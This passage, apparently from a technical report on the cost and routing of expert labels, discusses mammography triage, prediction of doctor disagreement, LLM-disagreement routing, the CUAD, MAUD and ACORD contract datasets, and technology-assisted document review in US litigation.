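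The trial both routed the scans and assisted the radiologists, and no group had only one of these changes. Removing the second reader from most scans would normally mean missing a few cancers, so the 76 extra cancers probably came from the scores and marks. The trial therefore supports the procedure as a whole but does not isolate the effect of routing.

### From clinical readings to labels

The trial covered clinical readings of patients' scans, not the labeling of training data. Scattered mistakes do less harm in a training set than in a clinic, so a labeling project can send a smaller share of its cases to specialists, though a test set needs more caution. The Swedish researchers also learned later, from biopsies and a cancer registry, which patients had cancer, whereas in most labeling projects the specialist's answer is the best available.

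Every woman in the trial also had at least one radiologist read her scan, so routing decided only who got a second opinion. But when a project relies on a proxy labeler, specialists never see the items that are not routed to them.

The method of saving readings does carry over. The third-reader rule requires two readings of every item before it can send any to a third reader, but a score available beforehand can be used to choose which items get a second reading. At $3 per reading, reading 10,000 photographs once and 7.2% of them a second time costs about $32,200, compared with $66,000 under the third-reader rule.

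However, doctors' likely disagreement about a case can be a better reason to send it for labeling than a high risk score. An obvious tumor scores high but may need no second opinion.

### Predicting which photographs will split the doctors

In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) trained models to predict which retinal photographs doctors would disagree about. Doctors had graded the photographs on the five-point scale for diabetic retinopathy, and on more than 20% of the images their grades differed over whether the patient needed a referral.

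The disagreement score is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of doctors who chose each grade. If two doctors say "mild" and one says "moderate", the score is 1 − (2/3)² − (1/3)² = 0.44. If all three agree, it is 0.

The usual way to predict this score for a new photograph is to train a classifier to predict the share of doctors who would choose each grade, then calculate the score from those shares. Raghu and colleagues instead calculated the score from the doctors' actual grades, then trained a model to predict directly whether the score would be high or low.

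The usual method, which calculates disagreement from a classifier's predicted shares of each answer, can go wrong when doctors have information that the model lacks. Suppose two patients have identical photographs but different medical histories, and every doctor refers the first patient while none refers the second. The doctors never disagree, so the correct disagreement score is 0 for both. The classifier learns that this photograph leads to referral half the time, so its predicted shares give a score of 1 − 0.5² − 0.5² = 0.5, the highest possible with two answers. A model trained directly on the scores learns to predict 0.

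Raghu and colleagues prove that the classifier's score is too high on average whenever the doctors have relevant information that the model lacks. The size of the error depends on how much the doctors' answers vary between patients who look the same to the model. Because the error differs between photographs, ranking them by score can put them in the wrong order.

The proof applies better to a clinic than to a labeling project, where annotators often see only the picture. But the direct method also did better in an experiment with no hidden information. Raghu and colleagues blurred ordinary images by different amounts and simulated labelers who made more mistakes on blurrier ones. The direct method predicted disagreement with an AUC of 0.880 on pictures of house numbers and 0.853 on small everyday photographs, compared with 0.758 and 0.791 for the classifier.

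On the retinal photographs the gains were smaller. The table compares the best version of each method on each task:

| What the model had to predict | Classifier's spread (AUC) | Direct prediction (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors disagree | 0.766 | 0.781 |
| Doctors disagree, with larger gaps counting more | 0.706 | 0.748 |
| Majority vote differs from the adjudicated grade | 0.790 | 0.810 |
| The same, when the majority vote is "no disease" | 0.813 | 0.846 |

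The last row may matter most to a labeling project. Most of the serious cases that Krause and colleagues' specialists missed by vote were of this kind, and a project can use a score that identifies them to send them to a panel even though the vote looks settled.

An AUC of 0.78 still leaves many disputes undetected. Suppose doctors would disagree on 2,000 of 10,000 photographs, and the scores of disputed and undisputed photographs follow bell curves of equal width. A second reading of the 2,000 photographs with the highest scores would then cover about half of the disputed ones. A second reading of 2,000 photographs chosen at random would cost the same $6,000 and cover about a fifth of them.

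Raghu and colleagues also ranked the photographs by how far individual doctors' grades fell from the adjudicated grade. The direct models' rankings were about as accurate as rankings based on five doctors' grades, and the classifiers' rankings were about as accurate as those based on four. The doctors' rankings had an advantage because they also used the adjudicated grade, which the models never saw.

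The direct method needs some photographs with several grades each, because a photograph graded once shows no disagreement. A project that labels everything once to save money would have to budget for repeat readings before it could train such a score.

### Sending experts to items on which language models disagree

When language models do the labeling, it costs little to run several of them on every item and find where they disagree before any expert starts work. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used such disagreements to improve the models' written instructions. The task was to sort tutors' remarks in mathematics lessons into 29 teaching moves, or none of them.

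Two education experts had spent six months labeling remarks, discussing disagreements and revising the instructions each week. He and colleagues went back to the earliest version and had six models from different companies use it to label 6,595 new remarks. For each remark they calculated

disagreement = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ 6

where p is the share of the six models that chose a particular label, and the sum runs over all the labels chosen. The result is 0 if the models all agree and 1 if they all differ. A three-three split gives 0.39.

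The researchers then tried three ways of using the experts. In the first, a language model proposed new instructions based on the disputed remarks, and the experts edited them. In the second, the experts answered a language model's questions about the disputes. In the third, each expert labeled 60 disputed remarks without seeing the models' answers and explained each choice. A language model then rewrote the instructions from those explanations. The researchers chose these remarks to cover as many competing labels as possible and used the disagreement score to break ties.

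Finally, the six models applied each version of the instructions to 4,032 remarks that the experts had labeled:

| Instructions | Hours per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest version | n/a | 53.4% |
| Language model's revision, no experts | 0 | 53.1% |
| The same, with experts editing 12 of 30 entries | 0.9 | 53.7% |
| Experts answered questions (best of four variants) | 3.0 | 60.5% |
| Experts labeled disputed remarks and gave reasons | 2.8 | 64.9% |
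| Experts' own final version | about 300, for the whole project | 57.8% |

Editing the instructions directly gained almost nothing, and a variant that kept the original text for entries the experts had not edited did worse than the earliest version. He and colleagues conclude that editing may be a poor use of experts' limited time. The language model had written its proposals without knowing which side of a disputed boundary the experts favored, so the experts may have spent much of their editing refining wrong guesses. Labeling a difficult case and giving a reason settles the boundary directly. The experts rated it the least mentally demanding of the three tasks, at 3.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5 for editing and 7 for answering questions.

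The experiment does not show that three hours can replace six months, because the experts had already finished the long project and knew the categories thoroughly when they began. They also did the editing first and the labeling last, and the editing covered a different set of labels. With only two experts and one project, the ranking of the three methods is more convincing than the size of the gaps between them.

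The main comparison also has no group in which experts explained *randomly* chosen remarks, so the gain might come from the explanations rather than from the choice of cases. Some separate evidence suggests that disagreement marks difficulty. The earliest instructions had an F1 score of 0.295 on the ten labels with the most disagreement and 0.660 on the ten with the least. The experts' explanations raised these scores to 0.568 and 0.727. To test whether disagreement is worth using, a project could have experts label and explain 60 disputed items and 60 random ones, then compare the two sets of instructions.

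### Choosing the question and the expert for $100

Routing can also account for differences in what experts charge and know. In *Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget*, Wu, Moraffah and colleagues (2025) tried to teach a language model new biomedical facts by buying answers from a team of experts. Their program chose both the question and the expert to answer it.

One study used 48,219 questions from medical papers published in 2024 that the model, Llama2-7B, had failed to answer. Twenty of the papers' authors served as simulated experts. Five of them were available in each round, at prices from $0.10 to $0.50 an answer, so $100 could buy between 200 and 1,000 answers.

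The program has two parts. One estimates which experts can answer which questions. The only firm evidence is that authors can answer questions about their own papers, so the training treats every other pairing as unknown instead of wrong. The other part picks combinations of question and expert, and learns from a reward equal to

(improvement in the model × variety of the questions) / cost

The variety term discourages paying twice for nearly the same fact.

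Wu and colleagues compared the program with 18 baselines, each pairing one of six ways of choosing questions with one of three ways of choosing experts (at random, the cheapest, or the closest match to the question). GPT-4o judged whether the trained model's answers captured the core of the correct ones. The program scored 18.2%, compared with 14.2% for the best baseline and 4.7% for choosing both questions and experts at random. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the program scored 16.7% and the best baseline 11.7%. Replacing the trained expert matching with simple text similarity lowered the program's score with this judge to 13.3%.

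The best baseline always used the cheapest expert. The same method of choosing questions scored only 10.0% when it used the closest match, probably because cheap experts supply several times as many answers for the same money. A project that sends every question to the best-qualified person may therefore do worse than one that uses cheaper experts.

Wu and colleagues repeated the test with five real experts (one doctor and four doctoral researchers). The program scored 15.2%, compared with 12.5% for the best of the four baselines and 7.5% for random choice.

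The prices were hypothetical, however. They reflected only the experts' relative salaries, and the experts answered during their normal paid hours. At $180 an hour, 50 cents buys ten seconds of a doctor's time. The budget also leaves out the cost of training the selection program, which ran on a machine with four high-end graphics processors. For a project with $100 to spend, the computing could cost more than the answers. The method makes more sense for a team that will buy many batches of labels in the same field. Its gains may differ with a newer model than Llama2-7B, which dates from 2023.

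### Auditing the cases that nobody disputes

Like the third-reader rule, routing by disagreement fails to send experts the items on which all the cheap labelers make the same mistake. He and colleagues note that their score measures disagreement, not whether a label is wrong.

Suppose several language models label 10,000 items and disagree on 2,000, which a doctor then labels for $6,000. If the models all give the same wrong label on 5% of the other 8,000, the finished dataset contains 400 mistakes that cannot be found by comparing their answers. Using models from different companies helps, since He and colleagues found that their answers varied much more than those of models from one company. Asking a model to imitate different experts added little variety. But even models from different companies can share a mistake, for example when the instructions are misleading.

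The remedy is a *random audit*, in which a specialist labels a random sample of the items that the rule would not send to one. Lawyers do much the same when they sample documents that their software has discarded. Here, an audit of 200 items would cost $600, a tenth of what the disputed items cost. If the doctor finds 10 mistakes, the estimated error rate among undisputed items is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 9%. If the doctor finds none, the rate is probably below 1.5%, but that could still mean up to 120 mistakes among the 8,000.

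The audit also tests the routing rule. If the doctor corrects 40% of the disputed labels and 5% of the audited ones, an hour spent on disputed items fixes eight times as many mistakes as an hour spent on audited ones. If the two rates are close, disagreement is a poor guide, and the project loses little by choosing items at random. If the audited mistakes have something in common, such as a finding that every model misnames, correcting the instructions and running the models again could fix it across all 8,000 items.

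The sample has to be random, as with prediction-powered inference. The specialist should also label the audited items without seeing the cheap labels or knowing which items belong to the audit. He and colleagues hid the models' answers and shuffled the remarks before their experts saw them, and the same precautions would work here.

An audit of a few hundred items can easily miss rare mistakes. If one item in 100 belongs to a type that every model gets wrong, a random sample of n items has a 0.99ⁿ chance of containing none of that type, which is 13% for 200 items and 5% for 300. In the MASAI trial, radiologists found one cancer in about 5,000 scans with scores of 1 to 7, so a random 200 of those scans would almost certainly contain no cancer.

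The trial's control group served as an audit large enough for such rare cases, since about half the women got two readers regardless of what their scans looked like. But the researchers did not run the software on the control group's scans during the trial, so they could measure only the overall effect and could not tell which of those cancers the rule would have left to a single radiologist. A labeling project can avoid this gap by scoring the audited items too and keeping the scores.

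## Contract datasets: law students label, attorneys review

Hospitals could turn old radiology reports into labels, but law has no comparable public source. Most contracts are confidential, and the notes lawyers make on them stay inside the firm. To train or test a model that reads contracts, researchers have to pay or persuade legally trained people to read and label them.

*CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) documents this labor in detail. The Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (CUAD) came from The Atticus Project, a nonprofit of legal experts, and took dozens of law students, lawyers and machine-learning researchers a year to build. It covers *contract review*, in which lawyers search a contract for terms that could cause trouble. For example, a company buying a competitor wants to know whether the competitor's customers can end their contracts if its ownership changes.

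The team took 510 commercial contracts, totaling 9,283 pages, from public filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Lawyers chose 41 types of clause, such as governing law, caps on liability and promises not to compete, and annotators marked 13,101 passages of these types. The marked passages make up about 10% of an average contract, and any single type about 0.25%, so most of the work is searching for them.

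### Seven steps from contract to label

1. Each law student trained for 70 to 100 hours, with video lessons from experienced attorneys, workshops, quizzes and sample contracts. The team also wrote more than 100 pages of labeling rules.
2. Students read the contracts and marked clauses in eBrevia, a contract review program.
3. Students searched for keywords to find clauses they had missed.
4. They exported the marked clauses into reports, one clause type at a time, and highlighted any that looked mislabeled.
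5. Experienced attorneys reviewed the reports, answered questions and discussed doubtful cases with the students until they agreed. The students then corrected the labels.
6. eBrevia's own AI listed passages that seemed to match a clause type but that nobody had marked. Attorneys and students added the correct ones and repeated the process until nearly all the suggestions were wrong.
7. Volunteers added yes-or-no answers for some clause types, and the team exported the data.

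The reports saved attorneys a lot of reading because they contained only the marked tenth of the text. They were sorted by clause type, which put similar clauses side by side and made inconsistent labels easy to spot. The reports left out clauses that nobody had marked, so only the keyword search and the software's suggestions could catch them.

Like routing by disagreement, the software check misses any clause that both the students and the software overlooked. Hendrycks and colleagues do not report a random audit, in which an attorney reads a few dozen contracts from scratch.

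### Is CUAD worth $2 million?

Hendrycks and colleagues call "over $2 million" a conservative estimate of the dataset's value. They assume that people reviewed each page at least four times, at 5 to 10 minutes a page and $500 an hour. Four reviews of 9,283 pages make 37,132 page reviews, so

- at 5 minutes a page: 3,094 hours × $500 = $1.55 million
- at 10 minutes a page: 6,189 hours × $500 = $3.09 million

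The $2 million figure corresponds to about six and a half minutes a page. It is a reasonable middle value, but a conservative estimate would be $1.5 million.

The $500 hourly rate is harder to defend, because it is what a large law firm bills its clients and students did much of the work. *ACORD* (Wang, Zubkov et al., 2025) values a later Atticus dataset at $550 an hour for attorneys and $150 for everyone else. If students did three of the four CUAD reviews and attorneys did one, the average at those rates is (3 × $150 + $550) / 4 = $250 an hour, which halves the total.

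The $550 figure is also a billing rate, and a project that hires annotators can pay much less. The ACORD project paid its students $20 to $35 an hour. The last row of the table uses $35 for students and the $150 lawyer rate from earlier examples.

| Hourly rates | Total | Per marked clause |
|---|---|---|
| $500 for everyone | $1.55–3.09 million | $118–236 |
| Students $150, attorneys $550 | $0.77–1.55 million | $59–118 |
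| Students $35, attorneys $150 | $0.20–0.39 million | $15–30 |

The cost per clause is also somewhat misleading, because annotators must spend time reading to establish that a contract has no liability cap, too. CUAD has answers to 41 questions about each of 510 contracts, or 20,910 answers. At $500 an hour, each answer costs $74 to $148.

The estimate leaves out training. If there were 30 students, their training took 2,100 to 3,000 hours, worth $315,000 to $450,000 at $150 an hour. Three quarters of the page reviews would have taken each student 77 to 155 hours, about as long as the training. A team planning a dataset this size could therefore save money by using fewer students for longer.

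However, the estimate probably overstates attorney hours because it counts every review as a full reading of the page, while the attorneys worked mainly from reports of marked clauses.

### What the labels bought in 2021

Hendrycks and colleagues trained models on 80% of the contracts and tested them on the rest. Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes how precise a model stays as its threshold drops and it finds more of the relevant clauses. A perfect score is 100%.

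RoBERTa-base scored 27.6% when trained on a tenth of the training contracts and 42.6% when trained on all of them, a gain of 15 points. Changing the model made about as much difference. With all the labels, the 2018 model BERT scored 32.4% and the 2021 model DeBERTa scored 47.8%. Training first on about eight gigabytes of unlabeled contracts added less than 3 points.

A lawyer using the software would have much less to read with the better model. When the threshold was set to find 80% of the relevant clauses, 8.2% of BERT's suggestions were right, compared with 44.0% of DeBERTa's. The lawyer would read about 11 irrelevant passages for each relevant one with BERT, and slightly more than one with DeBERTa.

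Going from a tenth of the training labels to all of them accounts for 72% of the dataset's cost, or about $1.4 million of the $2 million. The CUAD team got a similar gain from DeBERTa, which it did not pay to develop. DeBERTa reached its score by training on all of the labels, so they were not a bad purchase, but a project short of money should try the newest available model before it buys more labels.

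The team gave training and test contracts the same number of reviews, but a different split might have used the label budget better. Reviewing each of the 510 contracts four times takes 2,040 reviews. Reviewing only the 102 test contracts four times would take 408, leaving enough to review 1,632 training contracts once each, four times as many as the team had. The additional contracts would cost almost nothing to collect because they are public filings. If each tenfold increase in data kept adding 15 points, four times as many contracts would add about 9.

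The actual gain would probably be smaller, because improvement usually slows as data accumulate and a student reading alone would tend to miss the same unusual wording repeatedly. A cheaper compromise would be to label the training contracts with one student reading plus the software's suggestions, and spend all the attorney time on the test set.

### Current language models on the same clauses

A language model can now look for these clauses given only written instructions. In *ContractEval*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 19 models the CUAD test contracts and asked them to quote any relevant sentences or say there were none. The best two, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1, had F1 scores of 0.644 and 0.641. Running GPT-4.1 on the full test set cost about $50, while labeling those contracts by hand cost at least $300,000 at the CUAD paper's rate.

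Liu and colleagues also report a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall. Together, the two scores imply that GPT-4.1 had a recall of about 69% and a precision of about 60%. When a relevant clause existed, the model wrongly answered that there was none only about 7% of the time. Most of its other misses left out part of the marked passage, and the scoring counted these as complete failures. A lawyer who only wants to know where to look would find those answers useful, so the F1 score understates the model's value as a search tool.

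Newer results are higher, though different scoring rules make them hard to compare. *Semantic Atoms for Scalable Text Analysis in Data Analytics* (2026) reports average F1 scores of 0.787, 0.753 and 0.619 on CUAD for three systems that all used GPT-5.5. How each system divided up the task and handled the answers made a difference of up to 0.17.

Unlike CUAD, *A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) used no lawyer time on training labels. A large language model wrote the labels, other models filtered out the bad ones, and the team trained a smaller model on 89,517 of those that remained. Lawyers labeled only the test set of 24 contracts and 508 labels. At least two lawyers reviewed each contract, and a senior lawyer settled their disagreements.

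The small model had an F1 of 0.842, and five leading models without special training scored between 0.779 and 0.820. Lincoln and colleagues work for Onit, the company that makes the small model, and they did not calculate margins of error. With only 24 contracts, a lead of 0.022 over the best competitor could be due to chance. The more useful finding for a label budget is that training on machine-written labels was enough to match the strongest general models on this task, though establishing this still required lawyers.

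### MAUD: a lawyer checks every answer

The Atticus Project's next dataset required people to interpret clauses as well as find them. *MAUD* (Wang, Scardigli et al., 2023) covers 152 agreements for the purchase of publicly traded companies. For each agreement, annotators extracted the key clauses and answered up to 92 multiple-choice questions from an American Bar Association study. One group of questions covers what counts as a "material adverse effect", an event serious enough to let the buyer abandon the deal.

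Law students, again with 70 to 100 hours of training, worked in teams of three that had to agree on each answer. If they could not, an experienced mergers lawyer decided. A mergers lawyer then reviewed every answer, and a panel of three to five experts settled the hardest questions.

The project took more than 10,000 hours, or about 66 per agreement, compared with 6 to 12 per contract for CUAD. The paper values this time at $500 an hour, for a total of over $5 million. The 36 annotators were unpaid, so the total is the value of donated time. Students supplied much of that time, so $500 an hour is too high here as well.

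The reviewing lawyers reported agreeing with the students about 80% of the time. If the lawyers were right, roughly one student answer in five needed correcting, even after 70 hours of training and a discussion among three students. The 80% is only an impression, because the team did not keep the records needed to calculate agreement. Recording each student's answer before the discussion would have taken little effort and shown whether three students were better than one.

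To check the finished labels, Wang and colleagues had an outside mergers attorney answer the material adverse effect questions for 10 randomly chosen agreements. The attorney disagreed with 3 of 440 labels, but accepted the original answer on all three after talking to the team. The conversation may have influenced the attorney, but even if all three labels were wrong, the error rate would be under 1% on one of the hardest groups of questions. Lawyer review probably accounts for much of the improvement over the students' 80%.

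MAUD also includes examples of rare answers that took little expert time to create. Some answers appeared in fewer than three agreements, too few to divide among training, tuning and test sets. Instead of reading more agreements, legal experts edited existing clauses to change the correct answer. For example, they changed a clause that excused the buyer from selling any assets to win antitrust approval into one that set a dollar limit on such sales. An experienced attorney checked the edits. The team kept the 3,680 resulting examples out of the test set, where artificial clauses could have distorted the results.

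More labels still helped at this scale. RoBERTa scored 7.3 points higher when trained on all the examples than on half of them.

### ACORD: attorneys give most of the scores

Lawyers rarely write a contract from scratch and instead adapt good clauses from older contracts. ACORD, the Atticus Clause Retrieval Dataset, tests whether software can find such clauses. It pairs 114 search queries, such as "mutual liability cap", with clauses rated from one to five stars. Relevant clauses get at least three stars, and those that are also well drafted get four or five.

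Students with 5 to 10 hours of training found candidate clauses. Two experienced attorneys and one student then scored each candidate independently, using a four-page rubric. If their scores differed by more than two stars, or they disagreed on whether the clause was relevant, a panel of three to six attorneys reviewed the scores and brought them closer together. The final score was the average of the three scores.

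| | CUAD | MAUD | ACORD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training per student | 70–100 hours | 70–100 hours | 5–10 hours |
| First judgment | Students | Three students together | Two attorneys and a student, separately |
| Attorneys' role | Review marked clauses | Review every answer | Give two of three scores |
| Settling disputes | Students and attorneys discuss | Panel of 3–5 lawyers | Panel of 3–6 attorneys |
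| Labels | 13,101 | 47,457 | 3,491 scored pairs |
| Stated value per label | $153 | $105 | $286 |

Attorneys did perhaps a quarter of the readings for CUAD and MAUD, but gave two thirds of the initial scores for ACORD. ACORD's scorers disagreed seriously on 21% of ratings. Sending those ratings to a panel would add 0.6 to 1.3 attorney readings per pair and raise the attorneys' share of readings to about three quarters.

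The change fits the task because students can learn to recognize a liability cap, but judging whether it is the best one to copy depends on having negotiated such clauses. Even experienced attorneys may disagree, depending on their industry and which side they usually represent. Wang and colleagues therefore average the scores, which preserves some of the difference of opinion. They suggest that the ranking of clauses is more certain than the exact scores.

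ACORD contains 126,659 pairs of queries and clauses, but 97% of them received one star automatically. The team counted clauses from unrelated categories as irrelevant, reusing many of the labels from CUAD's annotators. This gives each query hundreds of wrong answers with almost no extra annotation work. Because these wrong answers are easy to rule out, the team also asked students to find about 20 clauses per query that came from the right category but did not fit.

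The paper estimates that annotation cost over $1 million but does not give the hours. Scoring alone would cost that much only if each of the three raters spent about 14 minutes per pair, which seems long for clauses that average 225 words. Either the students' searches and the panels account for part of the total, or the estimate is too high.

Early tests with GPT-4o suggest that software could take over the students' part of the work sooner than the attorneys'. When GPT-4o reordered keyword search results, it scored 81% on a measure of how many of the top five clauses were relevant, but only 17% when the measure counted just five-star clauses. The 17% score already allows for queries with few five-star clauses, though lawyers' disagreement about the ratings may explain part of the gap.

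### Programs written by a language model

CheXpert's rules for reading radiology reports took people months to write. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoPool*, have a language model write such rules for specialized tasks, using a small set of expert labels to test them. Each rule is a short program that reads a text and either gives a label or gives none. The method works in rounds:

1. The language model writes a broad set of programs covering all the labels.
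2. It writes more programs for the labels on which the current set does worst.
3. In later rounds, it loosens programs that are accurate but seldom apply, so that they cover more cases.
4. Fixed tests remove any new program that nearly duplicates another, is right less than about a quarter of the time, or lowers the score of the whole set.

After 12 rounds, the surviving programs vote on every unlabeled text. A simple statistical model, fitted to the expert labels, usually combines the votes with information from the text itself. The project then trains an ordinary model on the resulting labels.

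On a task about how chemicals affect proteins, a short run of three rounds cost $0.21. The finished programs from a full run could label 100,000 texts in 17 seconds, while GPT-4o-mini would take about 22 hours and cost $2.95. The programs also had a higher F1, 0.583 against 0.282, averaged so that rare labels count as much as common ones. Rules written by human experts scored 0.472.

The saving over a cheap language model is thus less than $3, which hardly matters to a project that pays specialists. The larger expense is the 500 expert labels used to choose the programs and combine their votes. At one minute per label and $180 an hour, they would cost $1,500, thousands of times as much as the programming. Xu and colleagues' results are best read as showing how to get more from those 500 labels.

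The method did worse on law, where the task was to sort clauses from consumer terms of service into nine classes of unfair clause. EvoPool's programs had an average F1 of 0.365, compared with 0.332 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.555 for 41 rules written by people. The programs labeled 79% of the clauses correctly, so most of their failures were on rare types, which are often the ones a lawyer most needs to find.

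Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to the programs not matching experts' reading of legal text. The legal task also had only 225 expert labels for testing programs, with fewer than ten for several clause types. These were too few to fit the statistical model, so the team used a majority vote instead. A stronger language model might not help much, since four different models wrote programs that led to nearly the same final accuracy on the chemical task.

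A legal team trying this method could first have a lawyer find or write a few dozen examples of each rare clause, as the MAUD experts did. It could also add the lawyer's own rules to the machine rules. Xu and colleagues compared the two kinds of rules, but nobody has measured how well they work together.

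## Document review in lawsuits: ranking, stopping and sampling

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other. If a company is asked for everything about the destruction of records, for example, it may have to search a million emails and files. It hands over the relevant ones, except those that are *privileged*, such as confidential advice from its lawyers. A lawyer must certify that the search was reasonable. The contract projects bought labels to train or test a model, but in a lawsuit the labels directly determine which documents the other side receives.

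In *Where the Money Goes* (2012), Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras of RAND, a nonprofit research institution, collected cost data on 57 cases from eight very large companies. Reviewing the documents typically made up 73% of the cost of producing them, compared with 19% for processing the files and 8% for collecting them. The companies picked the cases themselves, so the figures may not be typical, and they are now old.

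At 50 documents an hour and the $150 hourly rate from earlier examples, a lawyer's review costs $3 per document, or $3 million for a million documents. Lawyers cannot read much faster. The highest speed that Pace and Zakaras found anyone claiming was about 100 documents an hour, or 36 seconds each. A trained speed reader can skim about 600 words in 36 seconds and understand half of them.

Reading every document does not guarantee good labels. In an experiment that Pace and Zakaras describe, seven teams of attorneys with the same training and instructions reviewed the same 28,000 documents, grouped into 12,000 families. One team marked 23% of the families relevant and another marked 54%.

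### How ranking works

In *technology-assisted review*, lawyers read only a small part of the collection and software decides which part. The version known as continuous active learning, or continuous learning, works like this:

1. A lawyer runs a keyword search and labels a first batch of the results, for example 1,000 documents.
2. Software trains a model on those labels and scores every unread document by how likely it is to be relevant.
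3. The lawyer reads and labels the 1,000 documents with the highest scores.
4. The software retrains the model on all the labels so far and ranks the remaining documents again.
5. The lawyer and the software repeat steps 3 and 4 until a stopping rule ends the review.

Many commercial tools instead used a fixed training set. Lawyers labeled a random sample, the software trained on it once and ranked the documents, and the lawyers then reviewed them in that fixed order.

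Cormack and Grossman, in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (2014), compared the two approaches on eight review tasks, four of them from real legal matters. Whenever the procedure called for a lawyer's label, their software looked up the one that a reviewer had given earlier. They counted how many documents the lawyer would have to read, including the training documents, to find 75% of the relevant ones:

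| Task | Documents in collection | Relevant | Read with continuous learning | Read with 8,000 random training documents | Read with the best size of random training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 723,537 | 2,454 | 6,000 | 164,000 | 56,000 |
| 202 | 723,537 | 9,514 | 11,000 | 26,000 | 26,000 |
| 203 | 723,537 | 1,826 | 6,000 | 154,000 | 99,000 |
| 207 | 723,537 | 8,850 | 11,000 | 36,000 | 35,000 |
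| A | 1,118,116 | 4,001 | 11,000 | 204,000 | 85,000 |
| B | 409,277 | 6,236 | 8,000 | 21,000 | 20,000 |
| C | 293,549 | 1,170 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| D | 405,796 | 15,926 | 18,000 | 37,000 | 37,000 |

Over the eight tasks, continuous learning required 75,000 readings, or $225,000 at $3 each. Random training sets required 365,000 readings, or about $1.1 million, even though Cormack and Grossman chose the best training set size for each task in hindsight, whereas a real team would have to guess it.

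The gap is widest where relevant documents are rarest. In task 201, a random set of 2,000 documents would contain about seven relevant ones, too few to teach a model much. A keyword search finds more at the start, and each later batch adds others. Keywords matter less once the model is running, but they can be vital at the start. When Cormack and Grossman started continuous learning from 1,000 random documents instead of a keyword search, the results were nearly the same on seven tasks. But on task 203 the random batch contained only two relevant documents, and the lawyer would have had to read 637,000 documents.

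Some lawyers preferred random training sets because they feared that a keyword search would teach the model a narrow idea of relevance. Cormack and Grossman reply that random sets can also miss some kinds of relevant documents. Suppose a collection has a million emails, of which 10,000 are relevant, and 100,000 spreadsheets, of which 1,000 are relevant. A random set of 1,100 documents would contain, on average, ten relevant emails and one relevant spreadsheet. More than a third of such sets would contain no relevant spreadsheet, so the model could learn that spreadsheets are never relevant.

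Cormack and Grossman also tested a method that sends lawyers the documents whose relevance the model predicts with the least certainty. With the best training-set size for each task, this method needed 83,000 readings, close to the number for continuous learning, but with 2,000 training documents it needed 763,000. Uncertain items are a good choice when the goal is an accurate model, but lawyers want to find the relevant documents, so reading those most likely to be relevant both finds documents and trains the model.

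The simulation may favor continuous learning somewhat. On the four tasks numbered 201 to 207, the stand-in reviewer's labels came from an earlier project in which Cormack had used continuous learning, so any relevant document that project missed would count as irrelevant. Continuous learning also won on the four real matters, which avoid that problem. However, the true answers there were the documents that the original lawyers had handed over, so missing a type of document that those lawyers never found would not lower any method's score.

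### One senior lawyer decides what is relevant

To compare review methods fairly, someone has to decide which documents are relevant. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to test search methods, had a Legal Track for this purpose. *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track*, by Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, describes a mock securities fraud case with seven requests for documents. Eleven teams, eight of them commercial, searched 569,034 emails from the collapsed energy company Enron.

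The organizers assigned one senior lawyer, called the Topic Authority, to each request. Before submitting its results, each team could consult the lawyer for up to ten hours about what counted as relevant. The lawyer's answers also went into written guidelines for the reviewers who would label the test sample. The lawyer later settled disputes over those labels.

Law students and other volunteers labeled the samples for four requests, and two professional review firms labeled the other three. The seven samples contained 49,285 documents, drawn more heavily from those that at least one team had called relevant. Each team then saw the labels for its requests and could appeal any it thought wrong by giving written reasons. The senior lawyer made the final ruling on each appeal, and labels that nobody appealed stood.

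The scheme needed very little senior time per label. Teams filed at most about 3,800 appeals, so the seven senior lawyers ruled on no more than 8% of the sample. Every team that appealed won at least 70% of its appeals. Having one lawyer decide also avoids the discussion that the retina panels needed to reach agreement.

The appeals process works only if teams look for mistakes. On the request about conversations with financial analysts, one team appealed nothing and the other appealed few of its disagreements. Hedin and colleagues consider the results for that request unreliable. On another request, one volunteer marked 64% of a batch relevant, compared with an average of 9% in the other batches, apparently after misreading the assignment. The appeals exposed this, and the organizers dropped the batch.

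In 20 of 24 submissions, teams used less than half of their consulting time with the senior lawyer. Teams that spent longer tended to score higher, but the correlation of 0.42 could be due to chance. In reflections that Maura Grossman, one of the seven senior lawyers, prepared for the TREC Legal Track, the lawyers put more weight on the quality of the questions than on the time spent. They found it easier to rule on particular documents than on whole categories, and good questions about borderline documents made them define relevance more precisely. That is a reason for a project team with ten hours of a specialist's time to read part of the collection first and bring difficult examples to the meeting.

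### Did ranking beat reading everything?

Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, used the 2009 results to compare technology-assisted review with reading every document. They took five submissions, each for a different request. Four came from Cormack's team at the University of Waterloo, which had used continuous learning, and one came from the search company H5, which had used many precisely written search queries. To estimate how well reading every document would have done, they took the first labels that the students and professional reviewers had given the samples and projected those reviewers' scores to the whole collection.

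| Request | Reviewers | Recall, assisted | Recall, by hand | Precision, assisted | Precision, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | Law students | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| Deals under an accounting rule | Law students | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | Professionals | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Destruction of documents | Professionals | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
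| Football and gambling | Professionals | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
| Average | | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The two teams read an average of 1.9% of the collection per request. They had much higher precision than the reviewers, and the difference in average recall was not statistically significant and came entirely from two requests. These results support the conclusion that ranking or well-written queries found about as many relevant documents as reading everything, with far fewer irrelevant ones.

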